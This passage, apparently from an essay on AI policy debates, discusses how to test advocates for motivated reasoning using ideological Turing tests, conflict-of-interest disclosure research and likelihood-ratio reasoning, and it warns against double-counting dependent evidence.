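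Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups in the FRI project could summarise each other's arguments well but barely converged. Passing the test therefore shows that someone understands an argument, but it doesn't show that they have assessed it without bias. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, students who knew the most about politics were among the most biased, so a well-informed lobbyist might pass easily and still be biased.

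Failing the test is not strong evidence of bias either, since an honest engineer may never have had time to read the best case for open weights. Advocates can also have a language model write a convincing answer. A live conversation would prevent this and let a questioner ask which part of the opponent's case the advocate finds hardest to answer. The proposed many-analyst study of open-weight release could include such an exercise before the teams see their data.

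### Disclosure of interests

Advocates who disclose their shares, donors and clients help other people decide whose claims to check. But disclosure can make advice worse, and it is a poor test of bias because a motivated reasoner who believes she is objective will disclose her interests as readily as a sound reasoner.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment reported in the 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants briefly saw jars of coins from a distance, then guessed their value with advice from people who had examined the jars closely. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in half of those cases the guessers knew about this incentive.

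| | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guess below advice by | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by an extra $2.67. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4.00, so the guesses went up. Guessers earned less with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because they felt freer to mislead after giving a warning.

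A policy analyst who exaggerated in print might lose her reputation, a risk that students guessing the value of coins in a jar don't face. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that disclosure can improve advice when advisers are free to avoid the conflict of interest, because many then do. A rule that AI evaluators must disclose their shares may therefore work best if it applies early enough for them to sell the shares or turn down the work. Legislators who read a disclosure still have to decide how much to discount the advice, and they could instead ask for a second opinion from someone without the same interest.

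### Combining the results

No single test settles whether an advocate is biased, so a critic has to combine several. Suppose he starts with even odds that motivated reasoning shapes the engineer's views on licensing. Before a trial of government reviews, she wrote that she would support licences for the most dangerous models if the reviewers caught at least eight of ten planted flaws. They caught nine, and she changed her position as promised. He thinks a motivated reasoner would have had a 20% chance of doing so and a sound one an 80% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for motivated reasoning.

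She then took part in a survey with randomised authors, and found more errors in a paragraph when it carried a safety group's name. He expects this from 60% of motivated reasoners and 30% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. His odds become

1 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. The numbers are invented, and another critic could defend different ones, but writing them down shows where the two critics disagree.

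He may multiply the ratios like this only if the results are independent once he assumes that she is biased, and also once he assumes that she is not. Otherwise, the ratio for the second result has to take account of the first. Suppose he repeats the survey four times with the same paragraph, and she remembers her answer and gives it again. She would do so whether or not she was biased, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. If he counted all five answers as separate evidence, he would get

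1 × 1/4 × 2⁵ = 8

and conclude that she was 89% likely to be biased, on the strength of one answer that he had counted five times.

Pieces of evidence about AI advocates are often partly dependent. A company that drops a safety pledge and then opposes a strict bill may have made both decisions for the same reason. Taken alone, opposing the bill might be twice as likely from a motivated company as from a sound one. But once a critic knows that the company has dropped its pledge, he might put the probability that it opposes the bill at 90% if it is motivated and 75% if it is sound. The second decision then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and multiplying the odds that the company is motivated by 2 would count much of the same evidence twice.
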